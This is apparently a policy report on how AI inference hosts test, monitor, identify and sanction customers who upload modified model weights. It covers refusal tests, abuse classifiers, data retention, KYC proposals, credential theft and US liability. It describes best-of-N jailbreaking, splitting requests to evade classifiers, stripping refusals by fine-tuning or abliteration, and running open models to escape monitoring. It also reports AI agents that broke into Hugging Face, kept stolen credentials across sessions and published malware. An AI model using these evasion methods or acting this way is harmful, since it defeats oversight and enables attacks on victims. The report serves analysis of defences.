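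Tests of what a model can do as an agent are far more expensive. An agent works on a task in many steps, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit for it, and at each step the model normally has to process the record of earlier steps. A test with 100 tasks of 200 steps, averaging 50,000 tokens per step, would use a billion tokens. At the same price, that would cost $1,000, about 600 times as much as the refusal test, and repeating each task ten times would bring it to $10,000. Storing partly processed text can reduce this cost substantially, but the host would also need specialists to build the tasks and interpret the results.

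The host would also have to isolate the agents securely. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested this way at OpenAI, which has far more experience running such tests than most inference platforms. It would make little sense to test every model fine-tuned for a task like writing recipes this way. A host could reserve the test for uploads that scored unusually high on cheaper capability tests, or for the most capable new base models, whose results would give it a baseline for judging models derived from them.

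### Testing the small firm's model

If the firm uploaded its Llama derivative to a host that ran these tests, the refusal test would almost certainly flag it. If the model gave harmful answers to 900 of 1,000 requests and the original Llama 3.3 to only 50, chance could not explain the difference, and accidental damage would be unlikely to. The host could then distinguish the model from the recipe-writing fine-tune derived from the same original.

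A Llama model with its refusals removed would probably score close to the original on WMDP, since removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything about malware. A much higher score would be more worrying, because it would suggest that someone had added dangerous knowledge. If the model resembled those that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests, it would probably do worse than the original on dangerous content in EMERGE, but it might not lie or discriminate any more.

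The firm would have no reason to dispute any of this, because it wanted a model that rarely refuses requests. Its analysts need help with malware, Ayala's classifier had to learn from violent text, and researchers such as Qi and Betley make unsafe models to study them. A host that blocked every model that failed a refusal test would turn all of these users away. It could instead ask customers what such a model is for before making it available, which would at least identify those who didn't know that their model had lost its safeguards.

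An extortion gang that uploaded the same file would get the same test results. To tell the customers apart, the host would have to look at who they are or what they ask the model to do.

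## Monitoring how a hosted model is used

Two customers who upload the same model weights may use them differently. A small firm might paste in malware and ask what it does, while a gang might ask for a ransom note addressed to a particular hospital. On a managed service, the host's software handles every prompt and answer, so the host could check them for misuse, which hosts call abuse monitoring. AWS and Microsoft explain how they do this, although mostly for models they make or sell.

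### From one request to a suspension

Suppose one of the firm's analysts also asks Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that AWS sells on Bedrock, how a piece of ransomware encrypts files. AWS applies its strictest monitoring rules to this model and to Fable 5.1.

Bedrock first checks the customer's data retention mode, before the model receives the request. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers choose a mode, and each model has a minimum mode. The `none` mode provides zero data retention, which means that AWS keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. Fable 5 requires `aws_review`, which lets AWS keep the text and have its staff read it, so Bedrock rejects requests to Fable 5 from customers who have selected `none`.

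Next, a classifier reads the text. AWS gives the most detail about the classifiers for customized versions of its own Nova models. These classifiers assign each prompt or answer a type of harm, such as inciting violence, and a level of confidence. Microsoft's classifiers assign a level of severity rather than confidence. A vague threat to punch someone might get a high confidence score, because it is clearly a threat, but a low severity score. The host decides which scores count as a flag. The analyst's prompt contains real malicious code, so a classifier might well flag it.

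A host can use the result to filter requests, blocking them immediately, or to look for misuse over a longer period. For the models it sells, Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time and separately looks for recurring behavior that suggests a customer is breaking its rules.

Some attacks are visible only over a longer period. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each version independently had a 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. A program that checked each request separately might miss the only one that worked, whereas a program that compared the requests would detect 300 near-copies of the same forbidden question.

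Larger operations can be split across even more agents and sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an attack on roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic reported in September. An AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Counting flagged requests won't always separate criminals from other customers. If a classifier flags 1% of an ordinary customer's requests, a customer with 200 flags in 1,000 requests will stand out. But a firm that analyzes malware could easily have as many flags as a criminal group.

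To compare requests, the host has to keep them or at least their scores. AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days. The main drawback of keeping requests is reduced privacy, since storing them costs little. A million requests a day, at 600 tokens each, would come to about 72 gigabytes of text in 30 days, which costs less than $2 a month to store at typical cloud prices.

If a classifier flags the analyst's request, an AWS employee may read it. AWS doesn't describe how it supervises these reviewers, but Microsoft describes how it supervises its own. Microsoft's reviewers can see only text that its system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests by number from secured computers, after a manager approves their access. Microsoft normally has an AI model do the review, and brings in a person when the automated result is too uncertain or automated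 review isn't available.

Finally, AWS may email the address on the customer's account to ask how the firm uses Bedrock. The firm could then explain what its analysts do. If it has broken the terms or doesn't reply, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock. A legitimate customer could therefore lose access because nobody reads that mailbox.

### What volume, timing and payment can show

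A host can also look for abuse without reading any prompts, because it knows when customers send requests, how many they send and how they pay. When a customer rents a machine whose memory the host can't read, the host may have little other information.

Managed services collect much more detailed usage data. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that all four count the tokens in each request. They also keep separate counts of the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers and the tokens it can reuse from earlier requests.

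This data helps the host detect stolen credentials. If the firm's account normally sends a few hundred requests during office hours and suddenly sends 50,000 overnight from another country, the host has good reason to contact the firm. Payment records can also expose fraud, for example when several supposedly unrelated customers use the same card.

Usage data is much less informative about purpose. A gang that generates 50,000 phishing emails and a shop that generates 50,000 advertisements might produce nearly identical records. Steady, heavy use of rented chips is just as ambiguous, because hosts want legitimate customers to use them that way too.

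One proposed method would reveal more than counting prompts but less than reading them. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Ansari suggests logging which experts a request activates to infer whether a customer is, for example, writing code or looking up facts. None of the four companies offers these logs to customers. The method also wouldn't work on the firm's model, Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model.

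Hosts tend to protect usage data less strictly than content. For certain models on its older serverless service, Microsoft doesn't share a customer's prompts or answers with the model's publisher, but it may share the customer's contact details and usage volume so that the publisher can get in touch.

### The rules depend on the model

AWS sets retention rules on Bedrock separately for different models. The table compares its October 2026 rules, which had not changed by November, with the rules for two other kinds of AWS and Microsoft service.

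| Service and model | Text kept for abuse detection | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| **Bedrock:** Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Possible for flagged traffic |
| **Bedrock:** most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | None listed |
| **Bedrock:** four OpenAI open-weight models | Exempt from the OpenAI rule | None listed |
| **Bedrock:** imported models | No rule listed | None listed |
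| **SageMaker:** customized Nova models | None, only classifier results | None |
| **Azure:** models sold by Microsoft | Samples, when the system detects signs of abuse | Possible |
| **Azure:** weights on managed compute | No monitoring described | None described |

Anthropic makes an exception for customers who qualify for its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program, giving them zero data retention on both Fable models until 31 December 2026. OpenAI's customers can also apply for zero data retention.

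AWS says that Bedrock "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms", and it doesn't exempt imported models. If the firm hosted its Llama derivative there, AWS could run the prompts through a classifier. However, AWS has published no rule under which it would keep the prompts for comparison or have a person review them.

The Nova arrangement shows that a host can monitor a model after a customer has changed its weights. AWS checks its classifiers' results for recurring violations and can then question or suspend the customer, as it can on Bedrock. It may also charge the customer for a job that fails because the model's answers break AWS's rules.

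Microsoft also monitors fine-tuned versions of the models it sells. With managed compute in the classic version of Foundry, the model runs on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages, and Microsoft describes no abuse monitoring. Its serverless service screens prompts and answers only if content filtering is on. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not Anthropic's models or the open models it gets from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI.

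Other platforms, such as Baseten, default to zero retention, but a host can still inspect text that it doesn't store. OpenAI, for example, automatically checks each request from customers with zero data retention.

### Why the developer's wishes matter so much

The differences on Bedrock mostly reflect what model developers require. AWS reviews customers' text only when the developer makes this a condition of access. AWS also consults the developer before exempting a customer from retention, and for Claude models, Anthropic decides who is eligible.

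Anthropic introduced its requirement on 9 June 2026 for a group of highly capable models that it calls Covered Models. AWS (2026) explained when it launched Fable 5.1 that the retention, safety review and access policies apply wherever customers use these models. Customers can use older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, on Bedrock without retention.

At first, customers also had to allow AWS to send their data to Anthropic. AWS's June launch post told them to do this by selecting a mode called `provider_data_share`. Three days later, according to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the models because of a US export control directive. Customers who had changed their settings could no longer use the models, but their accounts still permitted sharing. By October, Fable 5 was back on Bedrock, and AWS was reviewing the traffic itself without sharing it. Anthropic still required human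 review, but its own staff no longer needed to do it.

A developer with secret weights can make such demands because it can refuse to supply the model. It also has a reputation to protect, and it knows from its own tests which models are most capable. A host has less reason to monitor on its own initiative, since customers who dislike having their data retained can go to a competitor. AWS monitors Nova as a developer protecting its own model.

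This leverage disappears once the weights are public. OpenAI could ask AWS to keep flagged traffic from its open-weight models, but any customer who objected could download the same files and run them elsewhere. That is probably why these models are exempt. With an imported model, the original developer may not know the customer has it.

The host also loses the developer's help. Possibly no one has tested what the derivative can do, so the host has little basis for deciding how closely to watch it. Some warning signs also disappear. For example, a gang using the firm's model would not need to send 300 versions of a prompt, because the first would work. If the model refuses nothing, the host's classifiers may be the only safeguard.

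A host could still reasonably argue for lighter rules for a Llama 3.3 derivative than for Fable 5. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and is far less capable than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic allows customers to use without retention. But the comparison is weaker because Opus 4.8 has its developer's safeguards and the derivative doesn't. The argument will also get weaker as customers import more capable models.

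### Scanning images

Hosts are stricter about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Bedrock scans images that customers send and images that models produce. If it finds apparent CSAM, it may block the request and return an error. AWS may then keep the image to check whether the detection was correct, and may report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

For customized Nova models on SageMaker, AWS names two ways to find this material, hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares an image with known illegal ones. These hashes usually change little when someone resizes or compresses an image, unlike the file hashes that identify exact copies of weights. Hash matching can't detect new images, such as those a model has just generated, so a host needs a classifier to find them.

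OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images it suspects are CSAM for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention, because the law requires it to report apparent CSAM.

The host's decision is easier than with malware, where a security analyst can have a good reason to ask for an exploit. A business customer will almost never have a lawful reason to generate these images, so the customer's purpose hardly matters. AWS's description of image scanning on Bedrock doesn't exclude imported models, so the scanning presumably applies to them.

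### Which safeguards survive fine-tuning

Ansari's study covers 20 mechanisms by which companies could control AI models while people use them. Six monitor use, seven help verify that the records are true, and seven restrict what a model or customer can do. The mechanisms include token counts, output filters, limits on how many requests a customer may send, and the ability to shut down a deployment.

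Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Currently deployable** | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| **Near-term** | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| **Requires R&D** | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| **Speculative** | The mechanism exists only as an idea | 1 |

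A mechanism with the top rating may still work poorly against someone who tries to defeat it. Ansari assessed this separately for four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, end users and people who fine-tune models), each at three levels of skill and resources. Output filtering was adequate against two of the 12 combinations, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

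Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, but controls on the hosting platform can persist. Output filtering can be part of either the model or the platform. If the model checks its own answers, further training can change how it checks them. Training the model doesn't alter a separate classifier, although the model may then produce answers that the classifier wasn't designed to catch. Rate limits and account suspensions don't depend on the weights.

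If the small firm ran its derivative model on a managed service, the host could still filter answers, limit requests and close the account. But on a rented machine where the customer runs its own serving software, there may be no output filter, and the customer can remove any filter it installed.

The evidence for the ratings is fairly thin. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second gave lower ratings to the other two, which involved signed records of a model's tool use and monitoring of its written reasoning. Accepting those lower ratings would reduce the number of currently deployable mechanisms from 15 to 13.

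Ansari reports the agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, using a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The ordinary version gives 0.53. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Ansari acknowledges that neither figure is very reliable with only seven mechanisms.

The study also relies on documentation from May 2026, before Anthropic's retention rule took effect. It covers Bedrock in less depth than the other three services and leaves out Azure. It focuses on large commercial services and lists many uses of open-weight models as a gap in its coverage, so it can't show how often hosts apply these controls to customer-supplied weights.

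### What monitoring costs in privacy

A hospital may run its own model on patient records so that nobody else can read them. If the host kept every prompt for 30 days, the hospital would have to trust the host's staff and security. Stored prompts could also be exposed in a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

Other businesses have similar problems. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from more than 100 of them. Many work under rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. If they add another company that stores their data, they may have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts. AWS lets an organization restrict its accounts to zero retention, but the organization then can't use models that require human review.

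The simplest way to monitor use is to inspect each request and then discard it. AWS does this with customized Nova models, keeping the classifier results but not the text. Microsoft offers approved customers a similar option, called "modified abuse monitoring", in which it stops storing text for human review but may continue automated checks. If these checks detect signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer or ask them to accept human review again.

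The stored scores reveal a customer who repeatedly asks for obviously harmful things. They are less useful when an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, because each piece gets a low score and the host no longer has the text needed to connect them. For this reason, Anthropic argues that instant analysis isn't enough.

Its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the text in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons development or stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. On Bedrock, AWS operates the safeguards and the data stays within AWS. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that the system was in public beta.

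Anthropic designed this with banks and other large companies, which want to know whether an employee is misusing a model or an AI agent is out of control. It would be much less useful against a criminal customer, because the alert would go to the criminal. Anthropic also doesn't specify how long the time window is, and an attacker who spaced requests far enough apart might escape notice.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, deals with the first problem. It also searches for patterns in text that the customer stores or holds the keys to, but it reports the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI, which can then act against the customer without seeing the text. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can share the relevant prompts. OpenAI began testing the system with early customers in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data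 logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, so the two companies had evidently begun to compete on privacy.

Confidential computing lets customers verify what software is running before they send it data, which could give them stronger assurance about the host's classifier. In principle, customers could also run their own encrypted weights beside the classifier in this way. Ansari rates protected inference as near-term because the hardware is available, but found that none of the four companies offered it through their model services.

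In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists several unsolved problems with these designs, including software updates and appeals. Every time the host improves its classifier, the customer has a new program to check. Appeals would be especially difficult for the small firm. Its analysts could trigger the same high-severity malware alert as an extortion gang. If the firm couldn't share its prompts because they contained a client's data, the host would have to decide the appeal using the alert and what it already knew about the firm.

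## Identifying customers and acting on abuse

How much a host already knows about a customer depends largely on what it asked at signup. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to ask new customers for a lot of information, and several US proposals would apply similar rules to cloud companies.

### How a know-your-customer check works

To check a customer's identity, a business first collects a person's name, address and date of birth, or a company's registration number and the names of its directors and owners. It then verifies these details against something the customer doesn't control, for example by comparing a passport photo with a live picture of the applicant, or by looking the company up in a public register. Automated services charge a dollar or two to check one identity document.

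Next, the business checks customers' names against sanctions lists. US companies already cannot legally serve people on these lists, so American hosts have a reason to do this even without a KYC rule. The business also asks what each customer wants the service for, assesses the risk, and examines riskier cases more closely. Finally, it continues to monitor customers, because one that said it would sort support tickets but starts writing exploits needs another review.

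A small security firm should pass an identity check easily. It has a registration, a website, clients and perhaps insurance, and the host could phone a director to ask why the firm wants a model with its refusals removed. An extortion gang would need forged papers, a shell company or a recruit willing to lend a name. Some gangs can manage that, but a check would still make it harder for a suspended customer to return the next day with a new email address, and it would give the police a lead.

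Inference platforms usually ask for far less. A new customer can generally open an account with an email address or an existing Google or GitHub login, add a payment card or buy credit, and accept the terms. A bank has presumably verified the card's owner, so the card serves as a weak identity check, but the check fails if the card is stolen. Large customers tell the host more because they negotiate contracts and pay by invoice. Issues' *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in spring 2026, accepts that cloud companies probably collect some information about customers, especially big ones, but calls this "informal awareness".

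Some companies ask customers for more information before giving them access to particular models. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models. By late 2025, AWS was asking first-time users of Anthropic's models on Bedrock to describe their company and intended use. Customers who import their own weights into Bedrock don't have to state a purpose in the import request.

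### A scheme designed for large training runs

Egan and Heim (2023) make the most developed proposal for cloud KYC in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to know who was training the most capable AI models, and to be able to stop foreign militaries from renting chips that export controls prevent them from buying.

Under one proposal, the government would set a threshold of computing operations. A cloud company would have to verify any customer who exceeded it, keep records, look for fraud, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods improved.

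Cloud companies can measure how much compute a customer uses without looking at the customer's data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Rented access is easier to control than exported hardware, because a provider can switch it off at any time. For this reason, Egan and Heim preferred targeted checks to a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would push those customers to other suppliers.

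A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would also miss small firms and gangs. Suppose the government set it at 10²⁶ operations, the figure President Biden's October 2023 executive order used for reports on large models. An NVIDIA H100, a chip that many hosts rent out, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours. A customer running a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s day and night would use about 35,000 chip-hours a year and take nearly 2,000 years to reach the threshold.

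Lowering the threshold enough to catch a four-chip customer would also catch a huge number of ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim don't propose this. They limit their proposal to developing AI systems and leave the compute used to run them for later work.

The scheme also assumes that the amount of compute indicates the level of danger, which is more reasonable for training a model than for using one. A gang could generate a convincing ransom note with a few thousand tokens, which takes little compute. A hosting platform that wanted to use KYC against this kind of misuse would need a trigger other than compute, such as a failed refusal test or a request for access to a very capable model.

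### US proposals and where they stand

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for customers of US infrastructure clouds, which let customers run software they choose. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to find out which customers were foreign, verify their identities, and keep details such as payment sources and IP addresses. The proposal would also have required a report whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

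The identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have applied to a foreign customer who only ran a model on a rented machine. It is less clear whether they would have covered a managed endpoint that accepts a customer's weights but not the customer's software. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that the training reports were based on. The identity checks were based on a different order, which Trump had signed in 2021, but Commerce did not bring them into force. In spring 2026, cloud providers still had "no binding obligation to verify their customers", according to Issues.

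SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have placed duties on operators of very large computing clusters. These duties would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed a way to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

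The shutdown requirement therefore also applied to running a model, but only for customers who used enough compute to trigger the other requirements. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Congress has concentrated on China. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, does not treat cloud services as exports. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip can therefore rent one in an American data center. *Issues* cites Shenzhen University, which used restricted NVIDIA chips through AWS. This became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

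The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the bureau regulate this kind of access and require licenses for it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It covers any foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That definition doesn't distinguish between training a model and running one.

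A narrower Senate version covers only "foreign persons of concern", such as companies from China, and only cloud infrastructure services, according to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, presents the narrower scope as a way to avoid overreaching into low-risk software services. That scope could also leave out some managed inference platforms.

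A cloud company could hardly comply with the Remote Access Security Act without knowing which of its customers were foreign, though the act would not itself create a know-your-customer (KYC) procedure. In August 2026, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still listed the House bill in the Senate Banking Committee.

US law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government on their own initiative, so a company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. The proposed Cloud Security Act would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office.

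Accounts of this bill conflict. In the same release, co-sponsor John Moolenaar said it would "require" companies to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also described mandatory checks, possibly based on an earlier draft. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act*, states the bill's purpose as providing "exceptions for notifications" to the government about specified foreign entities, which fits the voluntary version.

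| Proposal | Status | Would it reach a customer who only runs a model? |
|---|---|---|
| **Commerce Department rule (2024)** | Proposed; no binding duty by spring 2026 | Yes, if the customer is foreign and rents infrastructure |
| **SB 1047 (2024)** | Vetoed | Only if the customer also used enough compute to train a very large model |
| **Remote Access Security Act** | Passed the House in January 2026; in a Senate committee in August | Possibly, if the customer is foreign and uses controlled chips |
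| **Cloud Security Act** | Introduced on 30 June 2026 | It would permit a report, if the customer has links to a US adversary |

Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. None of the four proposals would have required a US host to verify the identity of a domestic gang running a 70-billion-parameter model on a few rented chips.

### When the account belongs to someone else

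A gang can also avoid an identity check by using the account of a company that has already passed one. Security researchers call this LLMjacking when the thief wants access to large language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes incidents that Mandiant, Google's security business, investigated at companies using several cloud and model providers.

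Most of the attacks began with a stolen or exposed credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Programs identify themselves to a cloud service with long secret keys, which developers sometimes leave in public code on GitHub. Anyone who finds a key can send requests that appear to come from the company.

Attackers also got around multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. One group set up a fake application page that sent people to a language-model service's real website, then asked them to copy a block of data from that site and paste it into the fake page. The data contained an access token, which proves that a user has already logged in, so the group needed neither the password nor the second proof.

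People who steal access to hosted models use it themselves or sell it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a resale service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while one victim's bill rose by almost $1 million. In another case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Resale also makes monitoring harder, because the host sees many criminals' requests mixed together under one legitimate company's account.

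Attackers can also use stolen accounts to run customer-supplied models. Muncaster (2026) notes in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that the attackers in Google's report used some stolen accounts to start machines with AI chips. In September 2026, Techzine reported Google's finding that a group linked to China was running open-weight models on compromised infrastructure to avoid the monitoring on commercial AI services. A gang could do the same with a Llama derivative modified so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The host's records would show a verified customer, who would pay for the chips.

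The host might notice the change in behavior, because in several of the incidents Sugue describes, the victim had never turned on AI services before the attackers did. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident, to cap spending, and to limit which models each key can use. A host could set low limits by default and contact the customer before the first model import or the first large chip rental. It would have to use a phone number or address recorded earlier, since an attacker who controls the account could change the current one.

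One attacker repeatedly created and soon deleted accounts inside the victim's system, and monitored the victim's charges on the billing page. Daily billing alerts might be too slow against such an attacker, because some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day. Google's cases come from companies that called in investigators, so they probably overrepresent large losses. Press accounts of the report don't include the total number of incidents.

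Suspending a stolen account stops the thief but may cut off a hospital or shop that depends on it. Revoking the stolen key and shutting down the machines the thief started would do less damage, if the host can tell those machines apart from the customer's own.

### What Hugging Face leaves up and takes down

The best-documented example of a host's enforcement involves public models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the AI news site Transformer on 11 November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face's public library held more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (Heretic is a tool that removes refusals). That is about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public models there in late November. Uploaders don't have to use these tags, so the true number of altered models could be higher, though some of the 6,500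 may be copies of one another.

In early October, Hugging Face removed one of them, an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. The same uploader's other altered version stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader reported that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A GLM-5.3 derivative from another uploader also stayed up. That uploader described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and said it had produced working ransomware in tests.

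Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* preserves this wording from May 2026, and a later capture dates the policy to April 2025. Violations are "subject to immediate action", according to another ConductAtlas extract.

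The first clause depends on what a model is designed for. Someone who removes a model's refusals may only want it to answer every question. Stokel-Walker quotes Weidmann, who developed Heretic, as saying the process turns a model into "an answering machine". If that is what the models are designed for, most of the 6,500 could be within the rules. The second clause could cover more models, but nearly any capable coding model can generate malicious code if it doesn't refuse, and it is odd to describe a file of numbers as attempting anything.

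Neither reading explains why Hugging Face removed one model that its uploader advertised for attacks and left up another whose purpose was apparently stated just as openly. The company did not respond when Transformer asked. It may have acted on a complaint about only the first model, or the second may still have been under review.

The policy is stricter about some other dangers. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a clause, apparently for Australian users, that requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimize the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The clause covers what a model could produce, whatever its uploader intended. A similar clause for malware would make it unclear whether many more models are allowed, including ones that security analysts use.

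The effect of removal depends on who wants the model. A skilled criminal could download the standard GLM-5.3 and alter it with Heretic, which is freely available. Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this in the Transformer article but still sees a difference between making such a model and handing it to everyone. The models are also becoming more useful to attackers. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and that, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

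### Storing a model and running it

Hugging Face's public library mostly distributes files that people run elsewhere, so the company has to judge a model by its description, its weights and perhaps a test. It can stop many people from getting a model by deleting one file, but it can't recall earlier downloads. An inference platform can take action over one customer's requests without affecting anyone else who has the same weights, though that customer can move the files to another host.

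Outsiders can also see far more of what a library does. Stokel-Walker could search the tags, read the descriptions and notice that a page had disappeared. Anyone with an account can report a model, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. When the small firm uploads a derivative to Bedrock, outsiders can't see it, so a journalist couldn't count such models and a hospital couldn't report one. The Transformer article therefore can't show whether inference platforms are stricter or more lenient than Hugging Face.

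### Other removals and a lawsuit

Hugging Face has acted much faster against files that attack the people who download them. On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had published fake models containing programs that steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). This decision was easier because nobody has a legitimate use for such files.

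How quickly a host acts still depends on somebody noticing the problem. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that, in the same month, people downloaded five other models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them for carrying a Windows trojan. A copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

After changing its policy in May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, carried out a far larger removal, deleting at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. Many had been used to make pornography without those people's consent. Civitai could enforce its rule on a large scale because such models are usually labeled with the name of the person they imitate. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then found that about 5,000 of the deleted models had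 been moved to Hugging Face, which had a different policy and did not respond to requests for comment.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, accusing them of stealing its customers' keys, using them to reach OpenAI's image generator on Azure, and bypassing the filters with their own software. They also sold this access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group used, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

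A lawsuit can reach people who can get around a suspension by stealing another key. But lawsuits are slow, and a small inference platform might not be able to afford one. Microsoft had strong reasons to sue, because the group was stealing from its customers and misusing a model that it sold. A host has much less to gain from suing a paying customer who misuses their own weights against a third party.

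### What hosts don't publish

None of these cases shows a host suspending a customer over the output of a model the customer uploaded. Such suspensions may well happen, since hosts have the contractual power and some run classifiers, but hosts and customers normally keep them private.

To judge how well hosts enforce their terms, an outsider would need to know how many customers they investigated and suspended each year, for what kinds of misuse, and how many got their accounts back on appeal. The figures would also have to separate cases involving customers' own weights from those involving models that the host sells. A total alone would be hard to interpret, because 200 suspended customers might all be criminals, or might be 20 criminals and 180 security analysts. Figures on successful appeals would help, but they would miss some honest customers who moved to a competitor instead of appealing.

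Knowing how each case began would also help. If most began with reports from victims or the police, the host's own classifiers would be contributing little. If most began with stolen credentials, stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have prevented them.

Child sexual abuse material is a partial exception to this secrecy. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children publishes yearly counts of the reports it receives from each company. These counts show that a company is looking for the material and finding it, but not how many of the images came from models customers uploaded.

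## Liability in United States law

If a host fails to detect a dangerous customer, the victims may sue it. Suppose someone at the small security firm uses its Llama derivative to write ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers for a week. The hospital loses $5 million, and a patient whose surgery it had to postpone is permanently injured. The culprit has vanished and the firm has little money, so the hospital and the patient sue the host.

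No US court appears to have decided whether a host is liable for what a customer's own weights produce. Judges would have to apply general rules, many of them state law, and much would depend on what the host knew and did. It might have had no sign of trouble, received a specific warning (such as an email from an earlier victim that named the account and attached ransomware the model had written), or attracted the customer by advertising models that never refuse.

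### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the hospital must prove that the host owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the hospital's loss.

Duty is probably the hardest of these to prove. Courts don't usually require a business to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. They make exceptions when the business has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, as a jail has with its prisoners, or when its own conduct helped create the danger. The host would argue that it only failed to stop someone else's crime. The hospital would reply that the host helped create the danger, because its software ran the model and delivered the code.

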